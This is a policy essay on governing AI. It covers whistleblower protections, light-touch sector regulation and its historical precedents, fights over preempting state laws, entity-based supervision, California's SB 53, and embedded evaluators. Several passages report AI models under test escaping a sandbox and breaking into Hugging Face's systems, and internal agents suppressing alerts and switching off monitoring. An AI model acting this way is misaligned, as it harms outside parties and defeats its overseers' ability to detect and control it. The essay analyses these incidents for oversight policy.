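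The rules also tend to cover only the employer. New York's law binds the firm that uses a hiring tool, although the firm and its auditor often can't see the vendor's training data. American discrimination law may reach further. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant sue Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. But a company that supplies the general-purpose model behind such software is one step further from the employer, and would have a better argument that it made no hiring decision.

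Bargaining does nothing for the teenager in Case A or the victims in Case D, who have no employment relationship with anyone involved.

### Staff at the AI developers

In cases B and F the developer is a workplace, and its employees may be the only people outside management who know what its models are doing. They can also have a lot of influence. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. They used that influence against the board that was supposed to restrain the company. Many of them were expecting to sell shares at the time, and staff with shares in a developer may not want it to slow down.

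Under American labour law, an employer must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but could refuse to discuss whether a model is safe to deploy. Safety staff therefore depend mostly on the right to report a danger without losing their jobs. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after this became public in 2024.

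California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of these employees specific protection. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. If an employee shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

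The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In Case B, it would cover the evaluator running the test but probably not a network engineer who noticed strange traffic to another company's servers. She would have to rely on an older California law that protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 does not protect contractors either, although developers use them for a good deal of testing.

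The EU protects more people. Its whistleblower directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. But the report must concern a breach, and it is uncertain how far the AI Act applies to models before release. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply nationwide and cover reports of AI security vulnerabilities as well as violations. As of August, Steptoe still listed the bill as only introduced. Jay Obernolte sponsors the House version, as well as the July FRONTIER bill, which does not cover whistleblowers.

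Case F is the hardest for all of these laws. A researcher who reports that models now do most of her company's research has not described a crime, and may not have described a specific danger. She may just think that nobody understands the work any more. A German-style right of consent would suit her better, because it applies to a system before anyone can prove harm. Elected safety staff would have to agree before a developer used a new model in its own research. A neutral chair, who should own no shares in the company, would settle disputes.

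## Light rules for general-purpose technologies

An American bank that refuses someone a loan must explain why, whether a clerk or a computer made the decision. People who see AI as a general-purpose technology want to rely on duties like this, which authorities already enforce.

Many of the rules and regulators needed to govern AI by sector already exist. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that US regulators applied sector rules to predictive software in employment, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT. A banking supervisor can recognise an unfair loan without first defining AI. Steven Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, calls this kind of regulation feasible and already under way. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, also prefer it, because they think comparisons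 with the atom bomb distract from practical work in each sector. Britain made it official policy in 2023, when the government gave existing regulators five principles for AI, including safety and fairness, but no new powers.

### How electricity came under control

Early wiring often caught fire. A group of insurers found electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills it insured, according to *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021). Insurers wrote their own wiring rules, and by 1896 the United States had five incompatible codes. That March, 23 people from insurance, manufacturing, architecture and the fire service met in New York to write a single code. They sent a draft to 1,200 reviewers and published the National Electrical Code in 1897. The minutes of the first meeting record a warning against copying London, where strict rules had supposedly made the business stagnate. Insurers charged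 less for buildings that followed the code, and many cities later made it law.

Insurers also paid for appliance testing. William Merrill, a young engineer who had inspected the wiring at the 1893 Chicago world's fair, opened a laboratory in 1894 with $350 of equipment and support from two fire underwriters' organisations (UL Research Institutes' *Our History*). It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose UL mark still appears on American plugs and lamps.

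This worked because insurers paid for the fires, and fires were common enough for them to learn which wiring was dangerous. Insurers could handle a chatbot that gives bad medical advice in much the same way. But they have no past losses to learn from for an AI catastrophe, which may be the first of its kind.

Electricity supply came under much heavier rules. Competing companies would have had to string parallel wires down the same street, so most towns ended up with one supplier, which could charge what it liked. Wisconsin's utility law of 1907 limited companies to "reasonable" rates (Wisconsin Court System's *Articles on Wisconsin legal history*). The state commission had to value each company's property, prescribe how it kept its accounts, audit them and keep track of all construction (NARUC's *History of Utility Regulation and Regulatory Agencies*). By about 1920 almost every state regulated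 its electric utilities, according to Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation*.

By the late 1920s, 16 holding companies controlled more than three-quarters of US electricity generation through layers of subsidiaries. State commissions struggled to keep track of them, and customers paid excessive charges, so Congress passed a federal law in 1935 (EBSCO's *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 (PUHCA)*).

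Ordinary law covered most of the rest. A company that left a live wire hanging over a street could be sued for negligence. But ordinary law had gaps. In 1899 Germany's highest court held that electricity was not a "thing", so taking it was not theft, and the German parliament passed a special law against it the next year.

Electricity is an awkward precedent for light rules. Toasters and lamps were lightly regulated, but power companies faced some of the most intrusive regulation in American business, and a frontier developer has more in common with a power company. Utility commissions focused mainly on prices, but when nuclear reactors made some power stations dangerous in themselves, Congress required licences for those stations. A hospital that builds on a language model also can't rely on it the way a toaster maker relied on a steady current, because the developer may change the model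 next month and neither the developer nor the hospital knows everything it can do.

### The internet in 1997

In his *Message to Internet Users on Electronic Commerce* of 1 July 1997, Clinton (1997) compared the internet to the steam engine and electricity. In *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, published the same day, the White House argued that the private sector should lead and governments should avoid new taxes, tariffs and bureaucracy, because rules for such a fast-moving technology were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". The president directed agency heads to encourage self-regulation wherever appropriate (White House, *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997). The following year, the White House (1998) issued a joint statement with Australia that used the phrase "light touch".

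The Framework did call for some government action, including strong copyright protection and a uniform commercial code, and it acknowledged that self-regulation alone might not keep electronic payments sound.

In October 1998 Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred states and cities for three years from introducing taxes on internet access or taxing online sales in ways they didn't tax other sales. States that already taxed access could continue. Online shops still owed ordinary sales tax in principle, but many didn't collect it, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1992 that a state could require only sellers with a physical presence there to do so. The Court dropped that rule in 2018.

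### Growth, privacy and competition

The Framework predicted that online commerce could reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century. US online retail sales were about $28 billion in 2000 and $1.2 trillion in 2024, when they made up 16% of all retail sales.

Light rules probably helped online business grow. Austan Goolsbee estimated in 2000 that enforcing sales taxes online could cut the number of online buyers by up to 24%. Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker (2011) found that after European countries tightened their privacy rules, online banner advertisements there became about 65% less effective at increasing people's intention to buy. But Britain had those privacy rules, and about a quarter of its retail sales are now online, a larger share than in the United States. European law may have limited the growth of companies that depend on advertising, such as Google and Facebook,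 more than it limited online shopping.

Self-regulation failed to protect privacy. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that at least 85% of commercial websites collected personal data and only 14% told visitors anything about it. By 2000 only 20% of sites in a random sample even partly met the FTC's four basic standards, and the agency asked Congress for a law. Congress had protected children under 13 in 1998, but it has never passed a general privacy law, and California passed its own in 2018.

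The Framework also predicted that widespread competition would define the online market. Instead, Google came to handle about 90% of American searches, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that it had kept that monopoly illegally. The government lost a similar case against Meta in 2025. Antitrust law is an example of an existing rule that applies to every technology, and the ruling against Google came 26 years after the company was founded.

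### An AI that prescribes in Utah

Utah offers a more encouraging example of regulating AI where it is used. A state office can suspend specific rules for a company testing an AI service if the company accepts certain conditions. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported that month. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, reviews decisions for the next 400 patients after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

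The stages suit common mistakes better than rare ones. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with 1 patient in 200. The chance that the physician sees none among the first 100 is

0.995^100 ≈ 61%,

but over 500 patients it falls to about 8%. If the mistake affects only 1 patient in 2,000, the chance of seeing none in 500 is still 78%. That is tolerable for a skin cream. For insulin, the state would need many more reviewed cases before it loosened control.

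Utah's prescription pilot has three features that the EU's rules for general-purpose models lack: a narrow purpose, agreement among doctors on what a wrong prescription looks like, and a regulator that can return the pilot to an earlier stage. Federal medical device law still applies, because Utah can waive only its own rules. But a medical regulator has no reason to ask whether the underlying model could also break into a computer network.

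### AI as normal technology

The best-known modern case for light rules is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies. They don't mean that it is minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

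Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating the invention of a method from the products that companies build on it and from the decisions of firms and people to use them. A laboratory may improve its model in months, but a hospital still has to buy a product, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator. They therefore expect large economic effects to take decades, which would give institutions time to adjust. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

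Slow adoption by institutions such as hospitals doesn't protect anyone from misuse, because attackers don't need their approval to use a model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) addresses this problem. It treats a measure as more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Limits on nuclear weapons were somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no such bottleneck, and freely downloadable models follow the best closed ones within months. A licensing regime would have to cover those models too, and keep expanding.

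Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Free software has been able to find security holes faster than any human for years, and defenders have benefited because they know their own systems best. To guard against biological attacks, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not an attacker used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this kind of patient work.

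Resilience also makes a school or small hospital pay to secure its network against a danger it didn't create, while the developer pays nothing extra. Kapoor and Narayanan present this as an advantage, but the law on dangerous products usually makes the manufacturer pay. A levy on developers could fund the defences without restricting what they release.

### Replies from people who expect faster change

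The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of this about the economy but not about safety. Kapoor and Narayanan report his view that AI differs even from other general-purpose technologies because its dangerous abilities can surprise its developers. This could justify banning the sale of some models. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) treats whether AI is a normal technology as the question underlying most others about AI.

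Other critics doubt that adoption will be slow. In a 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his co-authors argued that doctors, lawyers and programmers already consult chatbots without waiting for their employers to adopt them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a longer reply from 2026, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, though that would not make it wrong.

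The most important objection is that if models do the research that produces better models, progress in the laboratory could outpace every institution that is supposed to adapt to it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) now says his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as self-improving AI, though he isn't very worried about it.

The latest restatement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), goes a little further. It calls advanced AI transformative and says that institutions need serious reform. Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they are founding a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected papers written by AI agents. But they accept that AI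 has advanced rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check. Much AI research consists of such tasks, such as writing code that trains a model faster, so the rejections are less reassuring about self-improvement.

### What the events of 2026 add

The events of 2026 support both sides on different points. Employment has changed much less than agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index, as the normal view predicts.

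The year's incidents counted against the normal view on control. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Herbosch lists the RubyGems incident and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. None was a catastrophe, and a defender of the normal view can reply that better containment and security would have prevented them. But nobody at the companies had told the models to do this, and the 2025 essay had described AI as a tool that stays under human control.

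Public alarm is weaker evidence. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) traces the September 2026 wave of alarm to the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha has counted at least one wave a year since 2023. The break-in is stronger evidence than the resignation, which shows what one well-informed person believes, because a model actually did it.

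The year's events also showed that a government with only light rules can resort to extraordinary measures. On 21 May Kapoor and Narayanan warned that policymakers who neglected resilience would be forced into such measures. Three weeks later the export-control order on Anthropic's Fable model shut out foreign nationals, which Bullock notes meant in practice withdrawing the model from the public altogether. The order meets all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria for an extraordinary measure. A licensing act would meet fewer, because Congress would have debated and passed it.

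Some politicians use the language of light rules for a much simpler position that leaves out the investment resilience requires. In September the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate", and President Trump wrote that the government already had tremendous power over them (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)).

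### The fight over state laws

Since 2025 the main legislative goal of this tradition in the United States has been the preemption of state AI laws.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy. Senators tried a five-year compromise, then voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the whole provision, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

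The moratorium fitted the theory badly because light rules depend on existing regulators, and in the United States many of those are the states. They license doctors, supervise insurers and run most of the courts that hear injury claims. Under the moratorium, Utah could have kept its prescribing pilot, because the pilot makes AI easier to use, but a neighbouring state might have been unable to enforce a law that forbade AI to prescribe without a doctor.

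President Trump tried another route in December 2025. He signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States on that list could lose some federal broadband money. He also called for a bill to override state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. But a president can't cancel a state law by order. New York's governor signed a frontier safety law within two weeks, and Illinois passed one in 2026.

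The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 was narrower. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on the use of AI or general laws. This matches the theory better than the moratorium did, since it leaves the regulation of uses to the states and gives the regulation of models to a federal regulator. According to a document from Trahan's office, California's law on publishing summaries of training data would be preempted, while the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft made no distinction between the two (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

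The line between development and use is hard to draw. The draft counted training, fine-tuning and the decision to release a model as development. A state law forbidding companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm would be worded as a regulation of use, but a court might strike it down if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock thinks courts would look at a law's effect rather than its wording, and cites a 2012 Supreme Court case. Federal law stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Court held that the sales ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate.

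Bullock would accept a federal frontier law that replaced only the state frontier laws. He worries more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks become harder to deny. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained to Roll Call that the draft turned the current floor for state laws into a ceiling.

The bill lost support among safety advocates and some Democrats because of the clause, and by December the clause's supporters were in a weaker position. The three main bills of late 2026 leave it out, though several Republican leaders still want the industry to regulate itself.

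### Is the 1998 tax moratorium a sound precedent?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" moratorium on AI rules in 2024 and pointed to the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a model. The comparison is weak in several ways.

| | Internet Tax Freedom Act, 1998 | State AI moratorium, 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states could not do | Tax internet access, or single out online sales for tax | Enforce most laws that restrict AI | Enforce laws that specifically regulate model development |
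| Existing state laws | Taxes on access could continue | Blocked | Blocked |
| First term | 3 years | 10 years, then 5 in a compromise | 3 years |
| Federal rules in exchange | None | None | Risk plans, audits and incident reports |

The 1998 act mainly cost states revenue, which they could raise in other ways. If a moratorium stops a state from enforcing a safety law, residents may be injured, and the state can't undo those injuries when the moratorium ends. States also kept their laws on online fraud, consumer protection and privacy throughout the 1998 act's moratorium, so California could pass its privacy act.

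There is also little sign that the tax moratorium itself caused the internet boom. Congress's auditors reported in 2006 that, by the usual standard, taxes on internet access had no statistically significant effect on whether households took up broadband. Goolsbee's larger estimate was for ordinary sales tax, which many online shops did not have to collect under a 1992 Supreme Court ruling.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act is a better precedent for how long such a measure can last. Congress passed it for three years, extended it repeatedly, and made it permanent in 2016. The Great American AI Act draft also had a three-year limit, and by 2029 the companies that benefit from it would have good reason to ask for an extension.

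The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 let states tax online sales like any others but barred them from discriminating against those sales, a principle that carries over well to AI. A similar rule for AI might stop a state from punishing a landlord more severely for discriminating with software than for doing it by hand. It would not affect laws about dangers that only frontier models create.

### The six cases before existing agencies

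The table covers the United States.

| Case | Agency that already exists | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A. Suicide after chatbot conversations | FTC and state attorneys general | Act against unfair or deceptive business practices, usually after the harm |
| B. Break-in by a model under test | FBI and federal prosecutors | Investigate the break-in, but not supervise the test |
| C. Firm stops hiring beginners | None | – |
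| D. Help with a violent attack | Police and the FBI, for the attacker | Little about the chatbot |
| E. Slanted assistant | None | – |
| F. Automated AI research | None | – |

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The agency can sue a company that misleads parents, but it doesn't approve chatbots before release.

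In Case B, prosecutors normally must prove that somebody meant to access the computers without permission, which is difficult if the developer intended only a test. In Case D, federal agencies license gun dealers and inspect laboratories that hold dangerous germs, but they don't check software that explains how to misuse guns or germs.

The graduate in Case C could complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission about discrimination, but replacing beginners with software isn't discrimination in itself, and federal age-discrimination law protects only people over 40. In Case E, the FCC's remaining rules on political airtime apply to broadcasters. Europe's AI Office covers some of these cases, but only because Europe created it as a new regulator for the models themselves.

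Britain's experience supports the same conclusion. In March 2023, the government left AI to existing regulators. No sector regulator was responsible for testing frontier models, so in November the government set up an institute to do it.

In Case F, the Securities and Exchange Commission can require a listed developer to disclose material risks to investors, which protects their money, and CAISI can test models whose developers cooperate. No one is required to check how much of the research the models do. Yet self-improving AI is the discontinuity that Narayanan says could make his framework fail. A government that follows the framework would therefore still need someone inside the laboratories to tell it when to stop following it.

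## Supervising the company that builds the model

Product law usually applies once a company sells something, media law once it publishes, and the law on layoffs once it dismisses people. A developer can train a model, test it and use it to help build the next one without selling or publishing anything or dismissing anyone, so cases B and F can happen before any of these laws applies.

Events close to each case happened in 2026. Case B resembles the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes mainly to a research model used only inside the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that they decided the evaluation could continue. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their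 Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its test. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, 24 days after the alert.

The best evidence for Case F comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data from Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. At that speed, a yearly inspection has to cover about as much progress as two years brought at the earlier rate.

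### Leicht's case against the product view

Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, argues that regulators are wrong to treat AI as a product. He would rather regulate what goes into AI, such as computing power and the companies that build models, and focus less on particular results.

Leicht argues that product law can't weigh harms against benefits across different parts of life. The same general knowledge makes a model useful to both students and criminals, and a developer can't answer an injury claim by pointing to all the children its model has taught. This is partly wrong, since the FDA approves chemotherapy drugs that would be far too toxic to treat a cold, and the risk-utility test in American courts weighs a design's benefits against its dangers. But the FDA mostly compares harms and benefits for the same patients and one stated use. Leicht is right that no agency has the job of comparing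 a million better-taught children with one better-prepared attacker, although a regulator of computing power or companies would eventually have to make the same comparison.

Leicht also thinks that autonomous agents break the causal chain that liability depends on. An agent may serve many users at once, or act on instructions so vague that nobody clearly wanted what it did. Strict liability could then paralyse developers by making them pay for actions they couldn't predict. But employers pay for their staff's careless mistakes without predicting each one, and developers can make harmful actions rarer in the same way. In Case B the chain is short anyway, because one company built the model, ran the test and controlled the network. Leicht's argument works better for a shared agent whose users each asked for something harmless.

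Leicht's example of a harm that builds up across many products is the smartphone. If phones and social media damaged teenagers' mental health, the damage came from their spread and combination, and an inspector who examined the first iPhone would not have found it. This is convincing for cases C and E, where no single release does the harm. But his alternative doesn't obviously help in those cases, because a supervisor inside one AI company sees hardly more of the labour market or of public opinion than a product inspector does.

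Leicht's best argument is that product rules don't cover a model that a company uses only internally, and that developers who feel forced to race may break the rules and accept the penalty. Drug and aircraft law do regulate tests before sale, but they do so because the company plans to sell something. A model used only for research may never go on sale.

He adds that political capital is scarce, so campaigners who use it on product rules lose the chance of better ones. He accepts "some preventable near-future harms" as the trade-off, which the parents in Case A would be unlikely to accept. The choice may also be less stark than he thinks, since California's governor signed a frontier safety law and a companion chatbot law two weeks apart in 2025.

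### Rules for the company

One of Leicht's alternatives is entity-based regulation, which applies rules to a company and how it is run instead of to a particular model or use. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree about how far regulation should replace tort law, but they agree that large developers are a better target than models.

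One proposal's sample wording covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It uses spending instead of a training computation threshold because training computation has become a worse guide to ability. In 2024 OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models also do better when they use more computation to answer a question, which a training threshold does not count.

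Training computation is also hard to define, since it could include failed training runs or the work of generating artificial training data. In Case F, which is harder still, a model above the threshold discovers a better design, and the developer uses it to train a second model that is just as capable but falls below the threshold. Under a computing rule, the regulator must either exempt the second model or trace its descent from the first. A spending rule would still cover the company, whatever it trained next.

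LawAI, a legal research institute, still considers computing thresholds an excellent first filter if legislators combine them with other tests, such as evaluations of what a model can do. The July version of the FRONTIER Act combined a computing threshold with spending tiers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict supervision should be. It could range from requiring companies only to disclose what they do to inspecting them constantly, like nuclear plants. They are more specific about the risks that model-by-model rules miss. A company may guard a dangerous algorithm badly, fail to screen staff who could sabotage its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. If a very capable agent lacks knowledge of pathogens and a much weaker model has it, testing either one alone may reveal little risk.

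A supervisor could examine all of this. The company might have to report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in the models it is training, storing or using, and report big decisions in between. Nobody would then have to decide what counts as a new model, which is a difficulty with the SAFE AI Act's tests before internal deployment.

### How bank supervision works and fails

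Ball and Ramakrishnan take finance as their main model because they think a widely used AI system is more like a bank than a pill. A pill seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank whose controls fail can quickly make a safe product risky.

American supervisors keep examiners at the largest banks all year. The examiners read internal reports, question managers and check samples of loans. Supervisors rate each bank on matters such as capital, management and access to cash, and send it a confidential list of problems to fix. If the bank doesn't fix them, supervisors can fine it or restrict its business. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets, after the bank's staff had opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' consent. The Federal Reserve didn't have to show that any particular account was a defective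 product. The cap lasted seven years.

A supervisor of AI developers could copy most of this procedure, but nobody has a figure for how well a developer controls its models. Bank supervisors can use a bank's capital, which accountants have had a long time to learn to measure.

Supervisors can also be captured, meaning they become too close to the companies they supervise. Washington Mutual, a savings bank, supplied up to 15% of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. A Senate investigation found that examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank from 2004 to 2008, but the agency did very little to make the bank correct them. Washington Mutual's collapse was the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress then abolished the regulator.

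An AI supervisor would watch even fewer companies and recruit from the same small group of experts as they do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier law, lists 18 writers and advisers. Two of them, including Ball, have since moved to OpenAI or Anthropic, and a third now works for the state office that receives developers' incident reports. None of this is improper, but an official who expects to work for a developer next year has a reason to avoid antagonizing it.

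Supervisors keep their ratings of banks secret, partly because a bad rating could make customers rush to withdraw their money. Outsiders therefore can't tell a good supervisor from a lenient one until a bank fails. AI developers don't have depositors, so the case for secrecy is weaker, though a detailed report on a model's dangerous abilities could help attackers or competitors.

Examiners may also find a problem but act too late. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. An AI supervisor could also be too slow, since the intrusion at Hugging Face took days and a supervisor's letter can take months.

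### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California already has a partial version of entity-based regulation in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold, with heavier duties for those with large revenues. Although a company comes under the law because of a model, several of its duties concern the company's conduct as a whole.

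| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Threshold for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
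| Outside audit | Optional | Optional |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and follow it. Inside Global Tech's *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025) notes that the framework must cover the security of unreleased models and a review of risks before a company uses a model extensively internally. Large developers must also send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the National Law Review. This duty comes closest to Case F. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but a California Assembly analysis records that legislators made them confidential. They also cut the highest penalty from $10 million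 to $1 million, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

New York put its oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, so the office's staff can ask colleagues how to examine a company. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says both states considered requiring outside audits but dropped the idea. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* reports that Illinois became the first state to require such audits, and that only a few companies may meet the state thresholds so far.

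The Hugging Face break-in was the first serious test of SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and the law did not cover it. The Act counts risks from a model's development and internal use, but a risk is catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) lists four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside testing.

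California said the break-in fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed Wiener's stricter 2024 bill, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

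California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes claims of public nuisance and deception, legal grounds much older than SB 53. Bonta wants a court to change how the company works and take away any profits it made from risky practices. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

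The suit also shows why a state might want a supervisor. Bonta says the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open about them. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A resident examiner could have asked about this months earlier, without a lawsuit.

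### The White House accord

The Trump administration has chosen promises over rules. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes its four points, which include internal controls on what models can do, outside audits, and a board committee to review progress. President Trump called it "morally binding". It had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on the following:

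| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The accord covers the company as a whole, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, but it carries no penalty. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December and then giving the auditor very little to examine. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at certain danger points, according to a Future of Life Institute finding cited by KQED.

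Supporters can reply that the accord took effect faster than any law. Its first deadlines fall about three months after the signing, while most of the SAFE AI Act would apply only 18 months after passage. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start". Public promises can also become indirectly enforceable, because a state can sue a company, as California now does, for deceiving the public by claiming safeguards it lacks. But such a suit works best against a precise claim. The promise "We will hire an external auditor" is precise but requires little of a company. Promising "robust internal controls" requires more, but it is hard to prove that a company lacks them.

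### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outsiders already work inside the laboratories. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and it compared the six to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

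OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The organisations each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The scope may matter more than the redactions, because an evaluator who is allowed to examine only one model's behaviour can't report that the company has disbanded a safety team.

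Even narrow redactions can remove much of the useful evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November assessment, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. This worry is reasonable because a description of how to automate AI research could spread Case F to more companies. But without the evidence, readers can't check METR's estimate and have to trust its judgment.

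METR also criticised its host, writing that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

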